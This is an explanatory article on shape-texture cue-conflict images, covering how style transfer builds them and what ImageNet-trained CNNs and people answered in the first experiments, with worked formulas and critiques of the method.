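# Shape-texture cue-conflict images as a test of what vision networks encode

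## What question were cue-conflict images made to answer?

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another. Researchers show such images to computer vision systems to find out which cue decides the label. The best-known example, a cat with the skin of an elephant, comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). People readily name it a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, gave a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan". All its other categories, including every kind of cat, received about 0.1% in total. For the ordinary photograph of the same cat, the network ranked "tabby cat" first, at 71.1%.

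Cue-conflict images were made to try to settle a disagreement about how vision networks recognise objects. One view was that the networks assemble an object's shape from its edges and parts, and the other was that local texture is enough for them to recognise it.

### Classifiers, layers and units

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. Its makers train it on labelled photographs instead of writing rules for each category. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers (the weights) step by step so that the right label receives a higher probability. Most networks in this field learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard competition set holds 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and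 colleagues (2018) count about 40% of the categories as animals and 50% as manmade objects. Researchers often report "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the five most probable.

Training of this kind rewards a correct label regardless of the evidence behind it. Baker and colleagues point out that shape and texture are highly correlated in photographs. For example, things shaped like elephants have elephant skin. High accuracy on photographs therefore doesn't show which cue the network used.

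A convolutional neural network, or CNN, processes an image in layers. Each layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights (3 by 3 in VGG-19). The network slides each filter across the image, computes a weighted sum at every position and sets negative results to zero, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. The last layers turn the result into probabilities.

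A unit is one neuron or channel of a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for an image or a position in the image. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence its activation. In VGG-19, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer and 5 by 5 in the second, and it grows with depth. A unit in an early layer can therefore respond only to a tiny pattern. A unit in a late layer could respond to two ears and a tail in the right arrangement, though a large receptive field doesn't guarantee that it does.

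Selectivity is how much a unit's activation differs between images that have a property and images that lack it. A unit that activates strongly for pictures of wheels and weakly for everything else is selective for wheels. Neuroscientists apply the same idea to brain cells. *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels, 2018) compared CNN units with neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition, on the same set of abstract shapes.

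The dispute before 2019 concerned only CNNs. Vision transformers, a later design, cut the image into square patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers, and combine information across all the patches in every layer through an operation called attention. A unit's receptive field can therefore cover the whole image from the first layer on.

### What counts as shape and what as texture

Geirhos and colleagues define an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form. This is broader than the silhouette, which is only the outer boundary. For example, the line of a cat's foreleg against its chest is part of its shape but doesn't appear in its silhouette. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) instead uses "shape" to mean the two-dimensional silhouette, so a result about shape in one paper does not carry over directly to the other.

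Geirhos and colleagues adopt a definition of texture as an image or image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning statistics that stay the same from place to place. For example, two windows cut from different parts of a picture of fur contain much the same mix of colours, line directions and spacings. A photograph of many bottles side by side also counts as a texture, but a photograph of a single bottle does not, because a window over the neck differs from a window over the label.

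Fur and skin are easy to photograph as flat patches, but a bottle or a clock has no comparable surface. For such categories, Geirhos and colleagues took textures from pictures crowded with repeated objects, so these textures contain contours and even whole small bottles. The experiment therefore contrasts large and small scales more than outline and surface. It sets global shape, the overall arrangement of an object's contours, against locally repeating patterns that may include local shape, meaning a part or fragment of a contour.

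### Two hypotheses and their evidence

The shape hypothesis, as Geirhos and colleagues call it, was the common view for much of the 2010s. In this view, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote in 2015 that "the network acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category".

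Part of the support came from pictures of what activates a unit. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), selected one activation, set all others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to produce a pattern of pixels. In high layers the result often looked like part of an object. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes a progression from simple textures to more complex objects, but also calls interpreting such pictures subjective, because it typically relies on visual inspection by the researchers who proposed the method. In addition, a patch that an observer would call an eye has both a contour and a characteristic surface pattern, and the picture alone does not separate their effects on the unit.

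Behavioural tests gave firmer support. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) tested three CNNs on drawings of 61 common objects, shown in colour, in greyscale and as black silhouettes. Accuracy was roughly 80 to 90% in colour, fell by about 15% in greyscale and by a further 30% for silhouettes. People were more accurate than the networks on silhouettes but also found them the hardest. Since the networks still performed far above chance, Kubilius and colleagues concluded that CNNs "genuinely learn some abstract shape representations". They also tested nine invented figures whose overall proportions varied independently of their character (spiky, smooth or block-like). People group these figures by character, and the deep networks' outputs grouped them the same way.

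Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. They presented a probe object, a second object of similar shape but different colour, and a third of similar colour but different shape, such as a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. They gave the probe the label of whichever object was closer to it in the feature space of Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet. The shape match was closer 68% of the time on photographs from the original psychological studies and 97% of the time on a set collected from the web. The size of the effect varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed. But the test compared shape with colour, not texture. Two tuning forks may share a surface pattern as well as an outline, so a network that prefers shape to colour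 could still prefer texture to shape.

According to the texture hypothesis, object textures matter more than global shapes for CNN recognition. Some early evidence was a by-product of work on generating textures. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) described an image by how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds together, summed over all positions, which discards the location of every feature. They then trained a linear classifier to name ImageNet objects from these statistics. With statistics from the last pooling layer, it reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, against 88.6% for the full network, so location seems to add little on ImageNet. However, units that deep in the network have large receptive fields, so the statistics are not purely local and can still reflect sizeable parts of an object.

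In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) used the same kind of statistics to scramble images. Their method starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the statistics match those of a photograph, which preserves fragments of the object but not their arrangement. VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, labelled 90.1% of the clean images correctly and 79.4% of the scrambled ones, on which people do far worse. The same paper showed that a CNN restricted to small image patches can label most ImageNet photographs. The scrambling result is narrow because the synthesis method does not work for newer families such as ResNet, and it preserves by design the sort of statistics that a VGG network computes.

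Sketches are the converse case, with shape but no texture. Ballester and Araujo (2016), in *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, gave two ImageNet-trained CNNs 80 hand-drawn sketches in each of nine categories. In every category, the ten labels that appeared most often in each network's top-ten lists did not include the correct one. AlexNet's top ten included "safety pin" for 79 of the 80 aeroplanes, and GoogLeNet's included "hook, claw" for all 80. If these networks recognised objects by global shape, they should have recognised the aeroplanes easily.

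### Why silhouettes and drawings could not settle the matter

The safety pins suggest another explanation. Ballester and Araujo noted that the wrong labels mostly belong to objects made of simple, thin lines, and a pen drawing looks more like a photograph of a safety pin than like any photograph of an aeroplane. Baker and colleagues found the same pattern with 40 object outlines. VGG-19 ranked the right category first for none of them and included "envelope" in its top five for 19, probably because an outline drawing is black lines on white, like an addressed envelope.

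Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain shift. A network trained on one kind of image often fails on images with different statistics, whatever cue it normally uses. CNNs can learn to name line drawings. Ballester and Araujo cite a network trained on sketches that scored 74.9% on the full sketch collection, slightly above the 73.1% that people scored, although it also had access to the order of the strokes. A network that has seen almost nothing but photographs may therefore fail on line drawings because the lines are unfamiliar. Baker and colleagues accept that poor results on outlines do not rule out some use of shape in more natural images. Geirhos and colleagues ran their own silhouette and edge tests, found that the networks did much worse than people, and named domain shift as a confound.

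Success is easier to interpret than failure. Correctly classifying a silhouette shows that shape was sufficient for that image, and correctly classifying a scrambled photograph shows the same for local pattern. But neither result shows which cue influences the network more when both are present, as they are in almost every photograph.

A conflict image keeps both cues but makes them indicate different categories. The network distributes its probability over the categories, and the experimenter checks whether the top label matches the shape or the texture. In an early version, Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with texture from other objects, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples, and showed them to VGG-19. The shape category came first for 5 images, the texture category for 4, and neither for the other 31. This may reflect how the images were made, since cut-out shapes on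 a blank background could simply be another kind of unfamiliar image. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, sums up this experiment as classification by texture, which is more than those counts support.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid this by making conflict images with natural-looking statistics. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture statistics of another while keeping the first image's layout. They used only source pictures that all four of their test networks had labelled correctly, so that a wrong answer could not come from an object or texture the network had never recognised. This only partly worked, since they reported that a substantial fraction of the finished images was hard for both people and networks. When answers matched one of the two cues, people mostly chose the shape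 and the networks mostly chose the texture.

### Preferring, depending on and encoding a cue

Such a result shows that CNNs prefer texture to shape when the two conflict. Whether they can use shape, and whether they encode it at all, are separate questions. Suppose a woman knows her neighbour by his red coat and his limp. If he walks past in the postman's jacket and she greets him as the postman, she *prefers* clothing to gait as a cue. If he wears a plain jacket she has never seen and she recognises him by his limp, she does not *depend* on the coat. And if she can describe the limp when asked, her memory *encodes* it, even if she has never used it to recognise anyone.

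The label a network gives a conflict image is evidence of which cue it prefers. A test of dependence weakens one cue in ordinary images and measures the loss of accuracy. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) does this by blurring photographs to suppress texture and distorting them along a grid to suppress shape. A test of encoding examines the activations inside the network. A researcher can freeze the network and train a small additional model, called a readout, to recover the object's outline from those activations. If the readout succeeds, the activations contain that information, whether or not the network uses it to choose a label.

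Baker and colleagues use the term "latency problem" for the possibility that a network captures shape but other cues overshadow it in the final decision. Islam and colleagues object similarly that the conflict test measures only the network's output, so it cannot show how much of an object's shape the inner layers contain. The distinction between what a network contains and what it uses also makes the two hypotheses less opposed, because Kriegeskorte's sentence is about what a network has learned, while the texture hypothesis is about what matters most when the network chooses a label. A CNN could have units selective for the shape of a cat and still label the cat in elephant skin an elephant.

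## How does style transfer join one object's shape to another's texture?

A program generated the image of a cat with elephant skin from two photographs, one of a cat and one of elephant hide. It adjusted the pixels of a third image until that image resembled the cat in layout and the hide in surface pattern. The program computes both resemblances from activations inside a trained network, so that network determines what "shape" and "texture" mean in the finished image.

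Gatys, Ecker and Bethge developed the procedure in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) to render photographs in the style of artworks. One example shows the Tübingen riverfront in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. To make the conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the painting with a photograph of a texture.

### Matching the layout of one image

Style transfer uses a VGG-19 network already trained on object recognition. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the pixels of the new image change. Gatys and colleagues keep the 16 convolutional and 5 pooling layers and drop the last layers, which produce the category probabilities. One photograph, the content image, supplies the layout, and another, the style image, supplies the texture.

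The program first runs the content image through the network and records the activations of one layer. Write $P_{ik}$ for the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$ in the content image, and $F_{ik}$ for the same activation in the new image. The content loss adds up the squared differences:

$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}\left(F_{ik} - P_{ik}\right)^2$$

The loss is zero only if every channel has the same activation at every position in both images, so the features of the cat's ear have to appear in the new image where the ear is in the photograph.

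Activations in the lower layers determine the original pixels almost completely, so matching them leaves little room for a new surface. When Gatys and colleagues matched a layer in the second of VGG-19's five blocks, the painting's texture looked blended over the photograph. They settled on a layer in the fourth block, whose activations preserve the objects and their arrangement but leave the exact pixels fairly free, so edges and colours can change to suit the style.

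### Matching the texture of the other

The texture measurement is the one from the earlier texture-synthesis work of Gatys and colleagues. For each pair of channels in a layer, the program multiplies the two activations at every position and adds up the products:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k} F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

The table of these sums for all pairs of channels is the Gram matrix. An entry is large if the two channels are often active in the same places.

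Take a layer with two channels and four positions, and suppose that the first channel responds to wrinkles and the second to grey. Their activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The first channel multiplied by itself gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, and so does the second. The two channels multiplied together give 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, since only the third position is both wrinkled and grey. The Gram matrix is

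$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we shuffle the positions in both channels together, into the order third, first, fourth, second, the channels become (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The Gram matrix stays the same because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. It does change if we move one channel without the other. For example, if we start from the original order and shift only the grey to (1, 0, 1, 0), so that it occurs exactly where the wrinkles do, the off-diagonal entries rise from 1 to 2. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur, which suits a definition of texture as statistics that stay the same from place to place.

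In practice, the synthesised texture retains a little information about position. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box near the bottom left of one source picture reappeared in about the same place in the synthesised texture. They traced this to channels that are strongly active only along the image's borders, possibly because VGG-19 pads each image with zeros.

The style loss compares the new image's Gram matrix $G^l$ in layer $l$ with the style image's matrix $A^l$. For a layer with $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions, the contribution is

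$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

In the small example, suppose grey and wrinkles always coincide in the style image, so all four entries of its matrix are 2. Two entries differ by 1 between the two matrices, so this layer contributes 2 / (4 × 2² × 4²) = 2/256, or about 0.008. The full style loss is a weighted sum over layers, $L_{\text{style}} = \sum_l w_l E_l$. Gatys and colleagues used the first convolutional layer of each of the five blocks and gave each a weight of one fifth.

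### Adjusting the pixels

The program then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$$

Style transfer usually begins with an image of random noise. It runs the image through VGG-19, computes the total loss, and works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower that loss. Training a network uses the same calculation to change the weights instead of the pixels. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, then updates all the pixels, and the cycle repeats until the loss barely falls. An image of about 512 by 512 pixels took up to an hour on a graphics card of the time.

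Usually no image satisfies both demands perfectly, so the ratio of α to β sets a compromise. At 1 to 10,000, Gatys and colleagues obtained a texturised version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left. At 1 to 10, the photograph was clear but the style was weak. They chose values in between to get attractive pictures. This is harmless for art, but a conflict image is meant to test one cue against the other, and nothing in the method makes the two equally strong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that stylisation gives no explicit control over how much each cue contributes. The ratio does shift the overall emphasis, but the same ratio can leave the shape clear in one pair of photographs and obscure it in another.

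The style loss also explains why the texture in a conflict image covers the background. A Gram matrix sums over the whole image, and a photograph of elephant hide has wrinkles everywhere. If the new image had equally strong wrinkles only inside a cat that fills a third of the frame, its sums would reach about a third of the target. The optimisation can lower the loss by also spreading wrinkles around the cat, even though the content image is plain white there.

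### Why pieces of contour end up in the texture

Shuffling positions in a deep layer differs from shuffling pixels because each position there has a large receptive field. VGG-19's filters and pooling steps give each position in the deepest of the five style layers a receptive field 156 pixels wide, and a finished conflict image is only 224 pixels wide. If the style image is a crowd of clocks, a channel at that depth can respond to an entire clock face. The Gram matrix discards where the clock faces are, but the new image must still contain things that activate that channel, such as a round rim with hands inside it.

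Gatys and colleagues synthesised a "texture" from an ordinary ImageNet photograph, and the regions of the scene that survived intact grew larger with each layer they added. Leaving out the deep layers to prevent this doesn't work, because real textures need them too. Matching only the first layer produced images close to structureless noise, whereas matching every layer up to the fourth pooling layer produced textures almost indistinguishable from the originals.

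The textures in the conflict images also carry some shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, a critique published in 2025, observes that they preserve colour and local shape, including contours and parts of silhouettes, as in an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Kim and colleagues tested for this statistically by comparing how accurately ImageNet-trained networks identified each class from the stylised images with how accurately they did so from silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the stylised shape cue correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, and not with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the stylised texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape images, which it should not do if the texture contained no shape. This correlation could also arise because some classes are easier than others, but it agrees with what one would expect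 from the method.

Gatys and colleagues, who invented style transfer, did not think it could cleanly separate content from style. They remark that nobody can render a scene in the style of *The Starry Night* without structures that resemble stars.

### A faster method for stylising a whole dataset

Stylising the 1.2 million images of ImageNet at an hour each would take one graphics card about 137 years. Smaller images take less time, but the optimisation is still far too slow for a dataset of this size. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used a faster method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), to make a stylised copy of ImageNet for training networks. Huang and Belongie presented AdaIN in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017).

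AdaIN replaces the Gram matrix with two numbers per channel, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its activations over all positions. With $x$ for a channel's activations in the content image and $y$ for the same channel's activations in the style image,

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \mu(y)$$

The fraction removes the content image's mean and spread, and the rest of the formula replaces them with the style image's. For example, a content channel of (1, 0, 1, 0) has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. If the style image's channel has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the result is (4, 2, 4, 2). The result has the style channel's mean and spread, but it still peaks at the first and third positions, so the content image's layout survives. The formula doesn't adjust how channels vary together, which the off-diagonal entries of a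 Gram matrix reflect. Huang and Belongie nevertheless report that training with a Gram-matrix loss gives similar results.

A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted activations back into pixels. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings, with a content loss and a style loss computed in VGG-19. Stylising an image then takes a single pass through the two networks, which is nearly a thousand times faster than the optimisation and works for styles the decoder has never seen.

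Geirhos and colleagues applied AdaIN once to each ImageNet image, using the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. They chose AdaIN partly for its speed and partly because they planned to test the trained networks on conflict images made by the slower method, and did not want the results to depend on a single stylising technique. However, the two techniques are not fully independent, because both take their features from VGG-19.

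### What the standard set contains

Most later studies use the conflict images that Geirhos and colleagues made with the slow method. The shapes come from 160 colour pictures of single objects, ten in each of 16 categories. Five are animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and six are everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Every object is on a white background because neutral backgrounds gave better results in style transfer. The textures come from 48 photographs, three per category.

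Pairing every shape with every texture would give 160 × 48 = 7,680 images. The published set has 1,280, which one person can get through in a single 47-minute session. For each of the 16 × 16 = 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, Geirhos and colleagues drew source pictures at random and made five of the 30 possible images.

The 256 pairings include 16 that use the same category twice, such as the shape of a bicycle with the texture of bicycles, so 80 images in the set have no conflict. Because a correct answer to one of these images would match both cues, Geirhos and colleagues left them out when they calculated the bias, which leaves 1,200. Later papers often describe these 1,200 images as if they were the whole set. For instance, *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) gives the total as 1,200 images whose shape and texture classes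 never match.

The 1,280 images also vary less than one might expect, because they reuse the same source pictures. Each shape picture appears in 8 images on average and each texture photograph in about 27, and Kim and colleagues point out that some source pictures appear more often than others. If one of the three clock texture photographs is unusually easy or hard to recognise, it affects dozens of images.

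### Other ways to build a conflict

The simplest alternative to style transfer is to cut an object's silhouette out of a texture photograph, much as Baker and colleagues did. Geirhos and colleagues made such images as a control, leaving the background white and rotating each of the 48 textures to ten angles for variety. The images have no contours inside the object's outline, so only the silhouette conveys shape. CNNs favoured texture less strongly on these images than on the style-transfer images. Geirhos and colleagues considered this result much harder to interpret because the images separate shape from texture less clearly.

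Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) combined the two approaches in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They used the matching silhouette to lay a white mask over the background of each original conflict image. They varied the mask's opacity in six steps, from fully transparent (the original image) to solid white. With the solid mask, the object keeps its stylised texture and inner contours, but the texture no longer spreads beyond it. Psychologists similarly test children with real objects, whose texture ends where the object ends.

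Tartaglini and colleagues compared a network's late activations for a conflict image with those for two other images, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the shape match was closer in only 2% of trials with the original backgrounds, but in slightly more than half with white ones. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a shift in the same direction for networks' output labels. Masking the background raised the networks' shape-bias scores, although it left the object's shape intact. Some of the preference for texture in the standard set is therefore a response to the amount of texture in the frame.

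Other datasets take their textures from patterns that do not belong to any object category. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* uses one of these, Stylized Pascal VOC 2012, in which each photograph appears in five versions with five different textures, for a total of 21,845 images. Because the textures have no category label, the images cannot test whether a network favours the shape's label or the texture's. They do provide pairs that share a shape or a texture, which are useful for studying activations. Kim and colleagues' dataset, REFINED-BIAS, uses separate images for shape and texture. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. This avoids leakage from one cue into the other, but no single image puts the two cues in conflict.

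Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have recently become a practical tool for making textures. Making a conflict image with one would not require Gram matrices, but a trained network would still determine how the texture looked.

### A network's own features define the texture

The standard images, which test whether CNNs trained on ImageNet favour texture, rely on a CNN trained on ImageNet to define texture. VGG-16, one of the four networks in the original experiment, is closely related to the network that made the images. Kim and colleagues object that the stylising model's internal features define shape and texture, when human perception should.

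This definition of texture depends on what the network has learned. When Gatys and colleagues tried the same procedure on VGG-19 with random weights, it failed to produce textures. A trained network similar to AlexNet, an older and shallower CNN, produced worse textures with a grid-like pattern on top. The learned features also contain a good deal of information about categories. The Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer is nearly enough to identify ImageNet objects, and the deepest style layer is only a few layers before it. An image whose Gram matrices match those of elephant hide may therefore give any network with similar features very good evidence for "elephant", perhaps better evidence than hide would give a person. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), which compares CNNs, vision transformers and people, also generates one of its kinds of texture from Gram matrices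 in five VGG-19 layers, and describes the results as both semantically and perceptually similar to the originals.

*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Gram matrices agree with human judgements, using 5,640 texture photographs that people had assigned to 47 classes, such as "striped" and "blotchy". De Paolis and colleagues computed Gram matrices in five layers of each of 12 CNNs and used an algorithm to sort the photographs into 47 clusters by the similarity of their matrices. Identifying a photograph's class takes about 5.5 bits of information, and the best clusters supplied about 2.7. The algorithm did not use the human labels, so a trained classifier might extract more from the same matrices. Across the 12 CNNs, cluster quality did not correlate significantly with how well a network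 predicts primate vision, though 12 networks are few for such a test.

Despite this circularity, CNNs could still have favored shape. VGG-19 also defines the shape cue, through the content loss, so a network with similar features should respond to the cat's layout too. CNNs also showed some preference for texture on the filled silhouettes, whose textures are plain photographs. But "texture" has a narrower meaning than usual in a standard conflict image. A texture answer means that the network's label followed VGG-19 feature statistics that filled the whole frame and included pieces of contour, rather than the arrangement of one object within it.

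## What did people and ImageNet networks answer in the first experiments?

Geirhos and colleagues showed the same 1,280 images to ten people and to four CNNs trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 17.2% to 42.9% for the networks. This was one of nine experiments, which together collected 48,560 answers from 97 people, each of whom took part in only one experiment.

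### How people and networks gave their answers

Each person sat in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest, about a metre from the screen. Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze, and the image followed for 200 milliseconds. Random noise then replaced the image for 200 milliseconds. For the remaining 1.5 seconds, the screen showed 16 icons in a 4-by-4 grid, one for each category, and the person clicked on one. They could change their answer during that time, and only the last click counted.

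The short exposure and the noise were meant to make the comparison between people and networks fair. The four CNNs pass information in one direction only, while later visual areas in the brain also send signals back to earlier ones. Showing a noise mask straight after the image limits this feedback.

Before the experiment, people named all 16 category icons and practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each wrong answer. The instructions for the conflict images did not mention shape or texture. People were told to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and that there was "no right or wrong answer".

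The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet categories, many of them very specific, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Geirhos and colleagues mapped these categories to the 16 with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, so "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Many ImageNet categories belong to none of the 16. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose three most probable labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". Its answer is scored as "cat" because rabbits are not on the list. People couldn't answer "rabbit" either, because they had no rabbit icon to click on.

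The networks scored perfectly on the plain texture photographs because Geirhos and colleagues kept only source pictures that all four networks labelled correctly. They did not select pictures based on whether people could name them. In separate experiments, people correctly named almost all of the ordinary object pictures and 90% of the texture photographs.

### From answers to a shape bias

The shape bias counts only answers that match one of the two cues. Write $n_s$ for the number of answers that match the shape category and $n_t$ for the number that match the texture category:

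$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Suppose a network gives these nine answers:

| Shape | Texture | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | elephant | elephant | texture |
| car | clock | clock | texture |
| bear | bottle | bottle | texture |
| chair | bird | bird | texture |
| bicycle | dog | bicycle | shape |
| boat | oven | truck | neither |
| knife | cat | bird | neither |
| bird | keyboard | dog | neither |
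| clock | clock | clock | no conflict |

The calculation excludes the last image because its shape and texture belong to the same category. It also excludes the three answers that match neither cue. One shape answer and four texture answers remain, so the shape bias is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 and the texture bias is 0.8. These scores describe five of the eight conflict images. If the network had chosen the shape in the three images it got wrong, its shape bias would have been 4 / 8 = 0.5.

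Geirhos and colleagues excluded many answers from their experiment because they matched neither the image's shape nor its texture. They plotted the share for each shape category but did not print an overall figure. Kim and colleagues later ran a larger group of ImageNet-trained CNNs on the same images. With the labels restricted in the usual way, the networks' answers matched the shape for 20% of the images and the texture for 30%, on average, so about half matched neither. When the networks could use all 1,000 labels, the figures were 4% and 21%, so about three quarters matched neither.

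Suppose that half of ResNet-50's answers to the 1,200 conflict images did not count toward its shape bias. The score of 22.1% would then describe the other 600 answers, of which about 133 matched the shape and 467 the texture. The network would have chosen the texture for 39% of all the conflict images and the shape for 11%, so "77.9% texture" would be its share of the counted answers, not of all the images.

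### What they answered

The table gives the shape bias of people and of each network, and their accuracy on three kinds of image without a cue conflict. The silhouettes are the 160 object pictures filled in with black. A standard edge-detection program made the edge drawings from the same pictures. The plain textures are the 48 texture photographs. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be right about 6% of the time.

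| | Silhouettes | Edge drawings | Plain textures | Shape bias on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 87% | 90% | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 44% | 40% | 100% | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 49% | 28% | 100% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 18% | 100% | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 48% | 24% | 100% | 17.2% |

All four networks chose texture more often than shape, but to very different degrees. AlexNet's choices were split fairly evenly, whereas VGG-16 chose texture almost five times as often as shape. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference for texture in a much deeper network (ResNet-152), a network with denser connections between its layers (DenseNet-121) and a compressed one (SqueezeNet). A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also preferred texture.

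The edge drawings contain more of an object's shape than the silhouettes, because they keep the contours inside the outline. People did better on them, but every network did worse. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 54% to 18%. A network that recognised objects by their contours should benefit from the extra contours. However, thin lines on white are less like a photograph than a solid dark object, so the drop could come from domain shift.

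The ranking of the networks also depends on the test. AlexNet had the highest shape bias and was best on edge drawings but worst on silhouettes. ResNet-50 was best on silhouettes and had the second-lowest shape bias. Four networks are too few to establish a pattern, but ResNet-50 shows that a network can strongly prefer texture and still recognise objects from their silhouettes comparatively well.

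Another 32 people saw the filled silhouettes. People again favoured the shape, so style transfer does not explain their preference. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images.

### Did the instructions or the icons push people towards shape?

People given neutral instructions might have chosen the shape only because they thought the experimenter wanted that. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested two more groups of ten on the same images. They told one group to ignore the textures and click on the shape category, and the other to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category.

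The shape group answered almost identically to the neutral group. The texture group still showed a substantial shape bias, even though its members were trying to answer by texture. They were also slower, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds, against 828 in the neutral group and 827 in the shape group. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people use shape by default and find it extremely difficult to ignore.

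The response screen may also have influenced people's answers. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, its icons showed the objects' global shapes, much like silhouettes, and may have led people to look for a matching shape in the image. This effect would be greatest when someone was unsure which cue to report.

The control groups only partly answer this objection, because they used the same response screen. If the icons favoured shape, they did so in every group, so the agreement between the neutral group and the shape group is weak evidence against the objection. The texture group is better evidence, because its members knew to report the texture and still often chose the shape. The icons could not have influenced which cue they tried to report, but may have made the shape's category easier to find than the texture's in a second and a half.

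Other features of the experiment make it unlikely that the icons explain the whole effect. The grid appeared only after the image and the noise had gone, so it could affect which answer people chose but not what they saw, except through their memory of the icons from practice. People also named 90% of the plain textures by clicking on the same icons, so an elephant icon evidently doesn't stop people from reporting elephant hide when there is no competing shape.

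A direct test would show people the conflict images and have them choose among written words. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* replaced the icons with an alphabetical grid of category names in its human experiment, but the experiment used photographs with one cue weakened. It therefore can't show whether people would still choose the shape of a conflict image with names instead of icons.

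A more serious problem for the texture group is that the textures may be hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape in some conflict images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if people agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People told to report the texture may therefore have named the shape because they couldn't recognise the texture. This may also explain some answers under neutral instructions, in which case the 95.9% partly reflects how recognisable each cue was after style transfer.

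Like adults, children rely heavily on shape and not on texture. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann studied 146 children aged 4 to 15 in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), and one of their experiments used the conflict images. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the children then had unlimited time to point to one of the 16 icons on a printed sheet. The short response time is therefore an unlikely cause of the human preference for shape. The children still chose from the icons, however, so the results do not settle the objection to using them.

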